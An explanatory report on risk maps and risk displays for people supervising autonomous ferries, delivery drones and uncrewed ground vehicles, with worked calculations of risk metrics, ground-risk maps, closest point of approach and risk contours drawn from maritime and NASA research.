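# Risk maps and risk displays for people who supervise autonomous systems

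## What is a risk display, and why does a supervisor need one?

A risk display is a screen, or part of one, that shows a computed level of risk to a person who supervises an autonomous vehicle. For example, a supervisor ashore in a remote operations centre (a control room away from the vehicle) may be watching an uncrewed ferry steer itself across a harbour. A sailing boat comes out from behind a moored ship, and the ferry holds its course. The supervisor can leave the ferry alone, watch it more closely, or take over. If the ferry already has a plan for avoiding the sailing boat, taking over would be a nuisance and possibly dangerous. But its sensors may have missed the boat. A chart and a camera picture show where the boat is, and a risk display adds an estimate of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

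The shipping industry is already moving toward autonomous ships that people supervise remotely. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* cites the Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland and the ASKO barges as examples of this ambition, and describes remote control centres from which operators will oversee such ships and make critical decisions.

### The supervisor's job

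A supervisor monitors an autonomous system and can intervene, but does not steer it continuously. How much the supervisor has to do depends on the system's level of autonomy. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale of four levels. At level 1, a person controls the ship remotely, with some automatic functions. At level 2, called management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. At level 3, called management by exception, the system acts unless a person steps in. At level 4, a highly autonomous ship carries out its mission alone. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has used a different scale of four degrees, which runs from a crewed ship with decision support to a fully autonomous one and depends partly on whether seafarers are aboard.

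A ship's level can differ between departure, transit and docking, and an operator may be able to switch the ship from a high level to manual control. The ferry's supervisor works mostly at level 3.

A supervisor can take over without steering by hand. In the case study by Utne and colleagues, the remote operator plans the voyage, can change the route and, in an emergency, can order a fallback, which is either to manoeuvre around the nearest waypoint or to hold position under automatic control. The operator still has to choose between these options in time. *Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* (2022) attributes much of the new risk of autonomous ferries to this switch from autonomous to manual mode in a critical situation. *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* concluded that human operators have an active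 role in keeping such ships safe, beyond that of a backup.

The supervisor needs situation awareness at the moment of the switch. Since Mica Endsley's work in the 1990s, human-factors researchers have usually split it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. In the harbour, the supervisor perceives a sailing boat off the bow, understands that it is on a crossing course and that the ferry has not reacted, and anticipates that the two will meet in about a minute and a half.

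A person steering a boat builds up all three levels while steering, because the task requires them. A supervisor who has watched two hours of uneventful crossings, or who has several other ferries on the screens, may have only the first level and must build the other two while the distance closes. If that takes thirty seconds, a ferry moving at three metres per second (about six knots) covers 90 metres in that time.

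A second reason why long inactivity makes intervention harder is that automation handles the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to the supervisor. *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, from Ocean Autonomy, a Norwegian organisation in the field, predicts that operators will intervene less often but are likely to face more complex and urgent decisions when they do. The reasoning is plausible, but the prediction is not based on measurements. Incentives may add to the difficulty. *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* (Aarset, 2026) raises the possibility that penalties for taking control could influence safety decisions.

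The supervisor also has to judge what the ferry plans to do, which a camera picture does not show. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, drew together 100 studies and named opaque decision-making and poorly calibrated interaction between people and automation as main barriers to safe adoption. A poorly calibrated supervisor takes over when the ferry is right or leaves it alone when it is wrong. A risk display could help the supervisor get from perceiving a situation to anticipating what happens next more quickly, provided the number on the screen has a definite meaning.

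### Risk, risk models and risk metrics

Risk is what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, together with the uncertainty about all three. In *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026) write the first three parts as a set of triplets (E, Pr(E), C), a form they take from older work in risk analysis. Each triplet consists of a hazardous event, its probability and its consequences. For the ferry, the set might include one triplet for a collision with the sailing boat and another for running aground on the harbour's shoal.

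The triplets leave out where the probabilities come from. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes risk in four parts: the hazardous events, a scale of severity, the probabilities that connect them, and the background knowledge behind those probabilities. It treats a probability as a degree of belief given that knowledge, not a counted frequency. A risk of 0.1 based on years of accident data looks the same on a display as a risk of 0.1 based on three engineers' judgement, unless the designer shows the difference.

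A risk model is the calculation that turns sensor data, system status and assumptions into risk figures. The maritime work relies heavily on one kind, the Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each node represents a factor, such as visibility or traffic density, and each arrow runs from one factor to another that it influences. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it directly. When a sensor reports that visibility has dropped, the software recalculates every probability that depends on visibility.

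To build such a network, Utne and colleagues start with a structured hazard analysis, in which analysts list unsafe control actions and then identify the circumstances that could produce them. In their example, the hazard is that the ship does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. This could happen if the guidance system updates the route based on a wrong forecast of what another vessel will do. The software may also classify an iceberg as a cargo ship and predict that it will give way, or miss one obstacle and steer into it while avoiding the others. Factors such as weather, traffic density, the ship's speed and the reliability of its detection software contribute to these scenarios. Sensors can supply live data on some of these factors, but others have to come from historical data or expert judgement.

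The network outputs a probability for each possible outcome, but a gauge or a route planner needs a single number. A risk metric is the rule that turns those probabilities into that number. Gezer and colleagues grade outcomes on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and give them weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. They divide each weight by 256 and take the average, weighted by probability.

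The choice of this rule can change how two routes compare, even when the probabilities and severity weights stay the same. Suppose one route carries a 4 per cent chance of a critical outcome, such as a hull breach, and another carries a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic one, such as loss of life. Nothing else can go wrong on either route. The critical outcome has a weight of 64/256, or 0.25, and the catastrophic outcome has a weight of 1. Multiplying probability by weight gives 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 for the first route and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the second, so they tie. A metric that averages only the worst 1 per cent of outcomes gives 0.25 for the first route and 1 for the second, so the second route scores as riskier.

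Nobody has settled which risk metric is right. Gezer and colleagues cite two works on this. *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues, 2025) showed that the choice of metric changes the resulting decisions. *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Utne, 2025) found that the choice is still open.

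### Hazard displays and risk displays

Gezer and colleagues distinguish hazards from hazardous events. A hazard is a source of danger, such as a shoal or a nearby ship, even if it never causes harm. Running onto the shoal or hitting the ship is a hazardous event, the moment when things start to go wrong and harm will follow unless somebody regains control. Radar pictures, nautical charts and camera views with a box around each detected boat are hazard displays, because they show where the hazards are. A risk display shows how likely the hazardous events are and how severe their consequences would be.

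The same rock can therefore look different on a hazard display and a risk display. A hazard display shows the rock in a fixed position, but in the model of Gezer and colleagues, the risk at a point in the water can depend on the vessel's heading when it gets there and on its arrival time, since other vessels will have moved by then. Some factors that affect risk don't appear on a chart. In the same model, available rescue resources lower the severity of a collision, so two encounters with the same geometry can differ in risk because help is closer to one of them.

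In practice, the distinction between hazard displays and risk displays is not always clear, and a display's label is not a reliable guide to which kind it is. The "risk map" of Kaya and colleagues plots the probability of collision and grounding but not the severity, so it covers only one of the two components of risk. The closest point of approach, the collision measure most familiar to mariners, is the smallest distance two vessels will reach if both keep their course and speed. Unlike a plain hazard display, it predicts a future situation, but it includes neither a probability nor a consequence.

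Risk displays come in four main forms.

- A spatial map colours the area around the vehicle according to computed risk. The ferry's supervisor might see red water ahead of the sailing boat and paler water behind it.
- A display over time shows how risk will develop over the coming seconds or minutes, either for the current plan or for several possible actions. It can show the supervisor how long there is left to wait before acting.
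- A single gauge combines many indicators into one current level, usually against coloured bands. The Risk Barometer, a method from the Norwegian offshore industry, is a gauge of this kind.
- A coloured status reduces the reading to green, amber or red. The colour changes when the computed risk crosses an acceptability limit, a value that somebody has to choose.

### One risk model, two users

The ferry itself can also use the risk figure. Utne and colleagues distinguish two modes of risk control during operation, which they call equally important. In one, the human operator and the surrounding organisation supervise the system and control risk. In the other, which they call "supervisory risk control", the autonomous system does this itself. The term can be confusing because the supervisor is software. The human mode prevails at low levels of autonomy and the machine mode at high ones, and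 a ship may switch between them depending on the situation and the phase of the voyage.

In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, Johansen and Utne (2022) worked on the machine mode. They connected a risk model of the kind described above to a ship's control system and used risk as one of the measures governing how the ship operates.

There are good reasons for the ferry's planner and its supervisor to use the same risk model. Both need early warning that the ship is heading towards a hazardous event, and the causes to watch for are the same. Filling in the model's probability tables is demanding work, and sharing the model means doing it only once. The strongest reason is that a supervisor who takes over the ferry inherits a situation the planner has been assessing, and a display fed by the same model can show the assessment behind the ferry's last decision. Gezer and colleagues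 designed their planner to store the full set of probabilities at every point it examines, so that a person can later see whether collision or grounding was the main source of risk there and which factors contributed to it. They note that the resulting map could be sent to a remote control centre.

But Kristensen and colleagues point out that a risk model for the system's own use has to meet different requirements from one that informs a human operator, because its output must feed directly into a control system's decisions. In Gezer and colleagues' planner, one risk calculation takes about 0.19 milliseconds and a planning cycle lasts about 17 seconds, which leaves room for nearly 88,000 calculations per cycle, each producing a single number between 0 and 1. A person can use only a handful of numbers in that time and will want to know the reason for them. Sharing one model also makes the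 display a poor check on the ferry, because a boat missing from the model's data is missing from both the display and the ferry's decisions.

### The BREACH project

BREACH is a current attempt to build the two together. Ingrid Bouwer Utne, lead author of the 2020 paper and a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), leads the project with an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. CORDIS's *A human-like perception system for marine applications*, the project's entry in the European Union's research database, describes the aim as a single framework of quantitative risk models that supports both risk-based control by the autonomous system and decisions by human supervisors. The models are meant to cover hardware, software, human and environmental factors. According to the entry, no such framework exists yet, though this is the applicant's own assessment.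 The project concentrates on marine systems, but NTNU expects the results to apply elsewhere.

Published sources give different lengths for the BREACH project. Norwegian SciTech News' *NOK 29 million to make robots smarter*, the April 2024 announcement, described a five-year project with four doctoral and two postdoctoral posts. NTNU's *ERC Advanced Grant BREACH* lists people in all six posts but dates the project from 1 December 2025 to 31 December 2029, just over four years. A start in January 2025 would make it five years, but that date is only a guess.

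BREACH has begun to produce results. It partly funded the two papers already described, by Kaya and colleagues and by Gezer and colleagues, which both concern the machine rather than its supervisor. Kaya and colleagues had a simulated vessel plan routes past fixed and moving obstacles, with 50 trials at each of five settings that traded distance against risk. At the setting that most favoured short routes, the average route was 109 units long and the average accumulated probability of collision or grounding was 0.15. At the most cautious setting, the average route grew to 142 units and the modelled probability fell to zero.

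Gezer and colleagues added severity and simulated a vessel entering the harbour of Kristiansund, on Norway's west coast. They set the strengths of the influences in their network themselves and did not calibrate the network against accident data, so its values can rank places by risk but do not give the chance of an accident. Their planner also leaves out the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, so it may pass another vessel on the forbidden side if the computed risk there is low. A supervisor would need to know this before trusting an area that the map shows as low risk. Neither study included a human supervisor.

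## How is a map of risk across an area computed?

To make a risk map, software divides an area into cells and estimates the chance of an accident in each. It multiplies that chance by the number of people or things exposed and by how badly an accident would harm them. It then combines the hazards and colours each cell according to the result. The harbour maps in the previous section use a network of probabilities with many nodes. The arithmetic is easier to follow for a small drone, whose main danger is falling on somebody.

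### The value of one cell

Suppose a delivery drone flies over a city. All the figures in this example are invented. The drone goes into an uncontrolled descent 0.0001 times per flight hour, or once in 10,000 hours. It strikes anyone within an area of 10 square metres. The city has 5,000 people per square kilometre, and a person struck has a 0.3 chance of dying. The calculation is:

expected deaths per flight hour = descents per flight hour × impact area × people per square metre × chance that a person struck dies

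Five thousand people per square kilometre is 0.005 per square metre, so an impact area of 10 square metres contains 0.05 people on average. Multiplying by 0.3, the probability that a person who is hit dies, gives 0.015 expected deaths per crash. Multiplying that by 0.0001 crashes per flight hour gives 0.0000015 expected deaths per flight hour. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, the result is 100 times lower. The drone's failure rate and size are the same over every cell, so the pattern on this map comes entirely from the population figures.

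Suppose the display colours a cell red when its value is above an assumed limit of 0.000001. The city cell is red. If the designers change the chance of death from 0.3 to 0.1, the cell's value falls to 0.0000005 and it turns green, although nothing has changed in the city or on the drone.

The value is the number of expected deaths per hour of flight over such a cell. A drone flying at ten metres per second crosses a 50-metre cell in five seconds, which adds about 0.000000002 expected deaths to the trip.

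Published methods add more factors. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) lists the probability of an accident, the probability of hitting a given location, the size of the impact area, the probability of death, the shelter available and the population density.

### A ground-risk map of Turin

In *Ground risk map for Unmanned Aircraft in Urban Environments*, Primatesta, Rizzo and la Cour-Harbo applied this approach to an area of about 4 by 3.5 kilometres in central Turin. They used four layers of data: population density, obstacle height, shelter and no-fly zones. The building heights came from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and had a resolution of 10 metres. The population layer, which had 50-metre cells, and two no-fly zones over the main squares were realistic but invented.

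Each cell in the shelter layer has a score for how well it protects the people in it, from 0 for open ground to 10 for industrial buildings. Primatesta and colleagues gave 7.5 to cells with buildings and 2.5 to cells they had no information about.

The software models four kinds of failure. In a ballistic descent, the drone loses most of its lift and drops. In an uncontrolled glide, it comes down at an angle. It may also descend under a parachute. In a fly-away, the operator loses control while the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable. For each kind, the software computes where the drone is likely to land, allowing for uncertainty in its speed, direction and altitude, and then shifts the result to account for wind.

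The landing point can be far from the point of failure. The Heliscope Talon, a fixed-wing drone in the study, glides about 12 metres forward for every metre it drops, so a failure at a height of 50 metres can end in a crash 600 metres away. The value in a cell is therefore the risk of flying over that cell. A red cell doesn't necessarily mean that people there are in danger, because the people at risk may be several streets away.

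The angle of descent also changes the impact area, because a gliding drone sweeps a long strip at head height before it reaches the ground. For a person 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide, the study's formula gives an impact area of about 51 square metres for a gliding Talon and about 4 square metres for the same aircraft falling vertically.

The chance of death depends on the impact's energy and on shelter. An impact of 250 joules has a 0.38 probability of causing death where the shelter factor is 2 and a 0.025 probability where it is 10. Below 34 joules, the formula gives a probability of zero. A half-kilogram Parrot Bebop gliding at 7.5 metres per second carries about 14 joules, so its glides add no risk to the map.

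The software then adds the four results for each cell. *A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment* (Barker, Groom and Hogan, 2025), which discusses crewed and uncrewed vessels, offers a way to check whether a simple sum is appropriate. It distinguishes independent risks of the same type, independent risks of different types, and risks that depend on one another. The Turin results are all expected deaths from failures that Primatesta and colleagues assume to be independent, so adding them is reasonable. Deaths and repair costs would need to be put on a common scale before being added. Risks are dependent when, for example, a strong wind both makes a failure more likely and carries the falling drone towards a crowd. Multiplying the average chance of a failure by the average chance of the drone falling towards the crowd would then understate the risk.

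The table shows results for three of the study's six drones. Primatesta and colleagues used a limit of one expected death per million flight hours, which they took from earlier work.

| Drone | Mass | Lowest cell | Average | Highest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heliscope Talon (fixed wing) | 3.75 kg | 44 | 132 | 379 |
| DJI Phantom 4 (four rotors) | 1.4 kg | 0.14 | 3.3 | 28 |
| Parrot Bebop (four rotors) | 0.5 kg | 0.03 | 0.97 | 6.9 |

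*Expected deaths per million flight hours.*

The Talon exceeds the limit in every cell. The Phantom meets it only in a few sparsely populated areas. The Bebop's average is just below the limit, and a planned route that avoids the worst cells lowers its average to about 0.5.

These results depend heavily on the assumed failure rates, which are the same for all six drones: one ballistic descent per 200 flight hours, one uncontrolled glide per 200, one parachute descent per 100 and one flyaway per 250. These rates add up to 24,000 failures per million flight hours. Only ballistic descents contribute to the Bebop's risk, so raising their rate by 3 per cent would put its average risk over the limit.

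*Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022), a study of Seoul, assumed 30.23 system failures per million flight hours for a 1.1-kilogram drone flying at 30 metres. This rate, taken from published operating data, is about 800 times lower than the Turin total. With the Seoul rate and the same mix of failures, even the Talon would meet the Turin limit in every cell. The Seoul study also used a limit ten times stricter, so the restricted areas on the two maps cannot be compared directly.

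Primatesta and colleagues tested their map only in simulation. They cite earlier work suggesting that this kind of calculation largely agrees with the risk assessment method European regulators have adopted. This agreement is useful to someone applying for permission to fly, but it does not show that either method predicts how many people drones will kill.

### NASA's real-time assessment

The Turin map uses the same failure rate for a healthy drone and one with a failing battery. NASA's work replaces that fixed rate with an estimate that changes with the aircraft's condition. Ancel, Capristan and colleagues, in *Real-time Risk Assessment Framework for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM)*, fed a Bayesian belief network with live readings of satellite navigation, battery charge and voltage, the radio link and wind. The network outputs the probability of an unpowered descent.

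A second module predicts where the drone would come down. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for wind, drag and the time the drone takes to lose forward speed, and draws a potential impact area around the predicted impact points. The software divides that area into cells. For each cell, it multiplies the chance of impact by the casualty area and the population density, then adds up the results. It does this separately for people in the open and under different kinds of roof. The total is the expected number of casualties if the drone crashes.

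The ground station shows the drone's position, the potential impact area and a risk level of green, yellow or red. The level comes from a matrix with the likelihood of a crash on one axis and its severity on the other.

Ancel and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a simulated flight of an eight-rotor drone over NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. About 200 seconds into the flight, a battery fault raised the probability of an unpowered descent to 80 per cent. Few people were below, and the framework treated the flight as posing no risk to them. At 581 seconds, a second fault raised the probability to 85 per cent while a strong wind pushed the potential impact area towards people standing outside during a fire drill. Expected casualties exceeded 0.8, and the risk level rose from low to high.

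A display that sorts numbers into categories can hide risk, as it does for the first fault. The severity scale gives any value below 0.1 expected casualties a weight of zero. But the first fault carries an 80 per cent chance of a crash, so a weight of zero could still mean up to eight casualties in every hundred such emergencies.

The simulation tested whether the modules worked together. Ancel and colleagues had filled the probability network with arbitrary data, and they considered validating the casualty figures impractical because there were too few accident records. They cite an earlier study that adapted a casualty model to light crewed aircraft and found its results representative of historical rates. That gives the general method some support, but it is little evidence that the method works for drones, which vary much more in design.

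A later version, described in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022), runs on the drone itself, independently of the autopilot. It takes in health data about once a second and estimates the probability of losing control, navigation, communications or power to the research equipment. For loss of control, a table gives the recommended action for each combination of likelihood and severity. If the probability reaches 0.5, the recommended action is to land, however few people are below, so the first fault in the older simulation would now lead to a landing.

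Only one entry in the table refers the decision to the remote operator. It applies when the probability of losing control is below 1 per cent but the probability of a casualty is at least 75 per cent.

NASA tested this version in simulation and in flight on small drones. Ancel (2024) reports further flight tests in which the system could carry out its emergency actions automatically or through a pilot. Such tests can show that the software detects a fault and responds as designed, but a handful of safe flights is too few to check whether a stated casualty probability of 0.25 is correct.

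NASA has also built a web service for planning drone flights, described in *Ground Risk Informed Operational Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Cummings, Ancel and colleagues, 2024). It predicts an impact point for every 10 metres of a route and colours each part of the route by the probability of a casualty if the drone fails there. It uses wind forecasts, building outlines and historical population data for each hour of the day at a resolution of 10 metres.

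Cummings and colleagues tried it on an imaginary inspection of the Golden Gate Bridge by a 25-kilogram drone based in downtown San Francisco. The direct route had lower risk at 2 a.m. than at 3 p.m. The map showed higher risk around Golden Gate Park, so they moved the outbound route over buildings and then over the sea. This reduced the risk more on a summer Saturday than on a winter one, when the population was distributed differently. The example shows how a planner could use the map, but the casualty figures again come only from the model.

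### ARGUS: risk to a ground vehicle

The same method works when the vehicle itself is at risk. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) describes a planning system for uncrewed military ground vehicles, whose main hazard is detection by an enemy. The software divides the terrain into square cells, for example 25 metres wide, and calculates each cell's risk by multiplying the probability of detection by a factor for the consequences.

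The probability of detection is 1 close to an enemy sensor and falls smoothly to zero at the edge of its range. Intelligence staff may not know exactly where the sensor is, so they give each possible location a probability. Suppose a sensor has a 60 per cent chance of being on a hill from which it would detect the vehicle with a probability of 0.75, and a 40 per cent chance of being out of range. The expected probability of detection is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

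If one sensor would detect the vehicle with a probability of 0.45 and a second with a probability of 0.4, ARGUS multiplies the chances of escaping each sensor, 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, and subtracts the result from 1 to get 0.67. With a consequence factor of 0.5, the cell gets a risk of 0.335. Adding the two detection probabilities would give 0.85, which is too high because it counts twice the cases where both sensors detect the vehicle. For the tiny probabilities on a drone map, the two methods give almost the same answer.

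ARGUS then gives each cell the highest risk in its neighbourhood, to allow for the width of a group of vehicles, and draws the values as a continuous heat surface. A planner can ask for the fastest route under a risk ceiling, the safest route within a time limit, or a balance between time and risk. Beside the map, the screen shows how far the route runs through high-risk zones, how close it comes to each known threat, and a survival probability for the whole route.

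In simulations on a 30-square-kilometre Portuguese military training area, the fastest route was 4.45 kilometres long, took just under 20 minutes and had a survival probability of almost zero. The safest was 13.17 kilometres long, took 2 hours and 13 minutes, and had a survival probability of 36 per cent.

That percentage is hard to interpret as a real chance of survival. ARGUS adds up a logarithmic risk score for the cells along a route. The safest route's total is 20.28, for which the published formula gives a survival probability of less than two in a billion. The reported percentages all match the formula if each total is first divided by 20, a step that does not appear in the equations. The scores can still rank routes, since dividing them all by the same number does not change their order.

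In a field demonstration at ARTEX 25, a Portuguese Army exercise, the team exported an ARGUS route and loaded it into QGroundControl, the program operators used to control a surveillance vehicle called Vigilant. This showed that the file format worked for moving a route from the planning software to the control software. The demonstration did not test whether sensors detect vehicles as often as the map predicts, or whether commanders choose better routes with the map than without it.

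### Expected loss and the average of the worst cases

Expected loss is a risk metric computed by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. The drone calculation above uses it, with deaths as the loss.

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5 per cent. Suppose a vessel can take one of two routes. The first always costs 2,000 euros in wear and fuel. The second costs nothing 98 times out of 100 and 100,000 euros the other two times. Both have an expected loss of 2,000 euros, but the worst 5 per cent of outcomes average 2,000 euros on the first route and 40,000 euros on the second. The second average is higher because the worst five outcomes in a hundred are two losses of 100,000 euros and three of zero.

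Conditional value at risk makes rare disasters visible, whereas an average can hide them among thousands of uneventful trips. But the result depends on how many bad cases somebody decides to include. On the second route, the worst 10 per cent of trips average 20,000 euros and the worst 2 per cent average 100,000. The figure also relies on the least certain part of the model, because designers have little data on rare accidents.

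Conditional value at risk is also harder to use on a map because averages of the worst cases generally cannot be added along a route, as expected losses can. Suppose each half of a route has an independent 4 per cent chance of a 100,000-euro loss. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes average 80,000 euros for each half. For the whole route, the figure is about 103,000 euros, not 160,000, because losses rarely occur in both halves on the same trip. A supervisor therefore cannot judge a route by adding up the values that the map's colours represent, and the software has to calculate the risk for the route as a whole.

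### How the metric changed a vessel's path

Kristensen and colleagues compared three risk metrics on an autonomous surface vessel that followed an autonomous underwater vehicle. The metrics were expected economic loss; individual risk, which is the chance that a particular person is killed; and hazardous event probability, which leaves out how serious the event would be. They ran simulations and then field trials in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway. Each metric influenced the vessel's planned path.

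For example, suppose the vessel can go through rocky shallows, an area full of leisure boats, or a channel used by cargo ships.

| Route | Chance of an accident | Cost if it happens | Chance that a given person then dies | Expected economic loss | Individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky shallows | 0.02 | €50,000 | 0 | €1,000 | 0 |
| Leisure boats | 0.005 | €100,000 | 0.1 | €500 | 0.0005 |
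| Cargo channel | 0.002 | €1,000,000 | 0.05 | €2,000 | 0.0001 |

Given the same information about the same water, a planner that minimises the chance of an accident takes the cargo channel, one that minimises economic loss goes among the leisure boats, and one that minimises individual risk takes the shallows. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that designers need to consider how the metric could affect safety when they design the control system.

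The trials are stronger evidence than simulation alone because a real vessel had to plan with each metric. But they concern the vessel's own decisions and do not show which metric a human supervisor would understand best.

### What the grid does to the picture

Cell size can determine whether a map shows a danger area. In the invented delivery drone example, suppose that 200 people are in a market square measuring 50 by 50 metres, with nobody else nearby. On a map with 50-metre cells, the square has 80,000 people per square kilometre and a risk of 0.000024, which is 24 times the assumed limit. The cells around it have a risk of zero. With 200-metre cells, the same 200 people average 5,000 per square kilometre, and the whole cell is slightly over the limit at 0.0000015. With 400-metre cells, the risk drops to about 0.0000004, which is below the limit, so the map shows the market in green like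 the area around it.

Smaller cells help only if the data are equally detailed. The Turin map has shelter data every 10 metres but population data only every 50, so drawing it in 10-metre cells would not show where people stand within a 50-metre block. A two-dimensional map is also drawn for a single altitude, although a drone can drift further from higher up. *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023) criticises earlier route planning for working in only two dimensions and proposes a three-dimensional risk terrain for cities.

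Cell size affects route totals too. Cummings and colleagues add up the probability of a casualty at points 10 metres apart, and using points 5 metres apart would roughly double the total for the same flight. The ARGUS formula multiplies survival chances cell by cell, so halving the width of the cells would lower a 36 per cent chance of survival to about 13 per cent. Such totals are useful for comparing routes on the same grid, but they do not give the chance of something going wrong on a particular trip.

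Smoothing can have a physical reason. A falling drone may land anywhere within a wide area, so the risk of flying over neighbouring cells is similar. In the Turin study, a Talon that flies away could come down so far from its starting point that the risk from fly-aways is the same in every cell. Other smoothing only makes the picture look better. If software blends the colours between two cells, it shows a gradual change that nobody has calculated, and it may blur the edge of a wall or a shoal.

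Taking the worst value in a neighbourhood, as ARGUS does, keeps dangerous cells visible but makes the dangerous area look larger than it is. If a group of vehicles is 300 metres wide and the software searches 150 metres in every direction, one dangerous 25-metre cell raises the value of more than 100 cells. Safe gaps between threats can then disappear from the map.

Averaging can understate the risk even before anyone draws the map. The Turin software averages the shelter factor over the possible landing area and then calculates the chance of death. Suppose half of that area has a shelter factor of 2 and half has a factor of 10. For an impact of 250 joules, the chances of death are 0.38 and 0.025, which average about 0.20. Averaging the shelter factors first gives 6, which the formula converts to a chance of only about 0.05.

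The colour scale can hide detail as well. The population heat map that Cummings and colleagues describe adjusts its scale to whatever is on the screen. When the user views the whole flight, the map shows only that San Francisco is densely populated, and the busy parts of Golden Gate Park appear when the user zooms in. The map also leaves out the shelter that buildings provide, so a red area of offices may be safer to fly over than a paler park.

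Missing data are most dangerous when the software replaces them with an ordinary value. In Turin, the default shelter factor of 2.5 represents sparse trees, so an open square without data would look safer than it is. Historical population data do not account for an unannounced fire drill. A harbour map can use the same pale colour for water where the sensors have detected nothing and water they do not cover.

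A separate code for missing data avoids this, as long as the display gives it its own colour or pattern. The Turin map already marks forbidden cells with −1, which cannot be mistaken for a probability. In NASA's 2022 design, by Ancel and colleagues, the software checks how recently each message arrived. If the data are too old, it reports that they are missing and that it can no longer recommend a valid action.

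## How can a display show risk that changes over the next seconds or minutes?

When a map marks risky water ahead of a ferry in red, the supervisor must work out when the ferry will get there and whether the water will still be risky by then. Other boats move, so a gap that is safe now may close within a minute. The simplest way to add time to a display is to calculate and show when two vessels will be closest and how far apart they will be then.

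### The closest point of approach

The closest point of approach is calculated by assuming that both vessels keep their course and speed. Suppose a supervised ship is going north at 10 knots, or 10 nautical miles an hour. Another ship, 4 nautical miles east and 3 nautical miles north of it, is going west at 10 knots.

The calculation is easiest if we treat the supervised ship as standing still. Seen from its deck, the other ship moves west at 10 knots because of its own motion, and south at 10 knots because the supervised ship is going north. Let x and y be the other ship's distance to the east and north, and let u and w be its relative speed in those directions. Here x = 4, y = 3, u = −10 and w = −10. After t hours the other ship is at x + ut and y + wt, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance:

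distance² = (x + ut)² + (y + wt)²

distance² = (x² + y²) + 2t(xu + yw) + t²(u² + w²)

Plotted against time, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is 2(xu + yw) + 2t(u² + w²), and the ships are closest at the bottom of the curve, where the slope is zero. Solving for t gives the time to closest point of approach:

t = −(xu + yw) / (u² + w²)

For these ships, xu + yw is −70 and u² + w² is 200, so t is 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes. The other ship is then 0.5 nautical miles east and 0.5 south of the supervised ship, so they are 0.71 nautical miles apart.

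If t is negative, the ships are already moving apart. If the ships have the same course and speed, the distance between them never changes, so the formula divides by zero and the software needs a separate rule.

The result depends heavily on the other ship's speed. At 9 knots instead of 10, it passes 0.97 nautical miles away after about 22 minutes. At 11 knots, it passes 0.47 nautical miles away after about 20 minutes. An error of one knot barely changes the predicted time, but it shifts the predicted distance by roughly a third because it moves the other ship's predicted position by 0.35 nautical miles over 21 minutes.

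A forecast therefore needs a range. Suppose the company that runs the ship requires it to keep 0.6 nautical miles clear of other traffic. A display that shows only 0.71 suggests that the ship will comply, while a range of 0.47 to 0.97 shows that it may not. The range narrows as the ships approach. Six minutes before the closest point, an error of one knot either way gives a range of only 0.64 to 0.78 nautical miles. By then the supervisor can be fairly sure of the outcome but has much less room to change it.

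Risk depends on how likely a collision is and how much damage it would do, so even a perfect forecast of the distance is not enough to calculate it. The same 0.71 nautical miles could separate the supervised ship from a tanker that holds a steady course or from a fishing boat that often turns without warning. A collision is more likely with the fishing boat but more damaging with the tanker. As an invented example, suppose a collision with the fishing boat has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cause a loss of 200,000 euros, while a collision with the tanker has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would cause a loss of 50 million euros. The expected loss is then 200 euros for the fishing boat and 500 euros for the tanker.

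### Risk contours

A supervisor watching several ships on several screens cannot keep comparing distances and times for every pair of vessels. A risk contour shows a ship's safety margin as a line around it on the chart. *Risk Contours for Remote Operations Centres for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a master's thesis from KTH in Stockholm, proposes a contour that triggers a warning when it touches an object or another ship's contour. The warning also shows the operator which monitor needs attention.

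The size of the contour determines how early the warning comes. If each of the two ships above has a circular contour with a radius of one nautical mile, the circles touch after about 13 minutes, eight minutes before the ships are closest. The supervisor sees the circles touch but has to estimate the remaining time from how fast the ships are closing.

A circle is rarely the right shape for the contour, because a ship does not always move in the direction its bow points. For example, a ship heading north at 10 knots through water moving east at 2 knots will be a third of a nautical mile east of its original heading line after ten minutes. The thesis identifies wind and current as the two most relevant environmental factors for a ship's position, and concludes that the contour should point along the ship's actual track over the ground.

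A ship with a faulty rudder needs more distance to avoid something, even if its track is the same. According to the thesis, losing the rudder affects the contour more than losing any other mechanical system, and the contour should then keep its shape but extend further. If a fault doubled the radius around the supervised ship in the example, the contours would touch after about nine minutes instead of 13. The supervisor would gain four minutes, which the ship may need because it turns more slowly.

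In the thesis, people experienced in the field tested the contours in a simulator, then gave their opinions through questions and interviews. With the contour, they stayed farther from other ships and objects and acted earlier in risky situations. They also gave high ratings for how well they understood the contour and its changes between scenarios, and their feedback was very positive.

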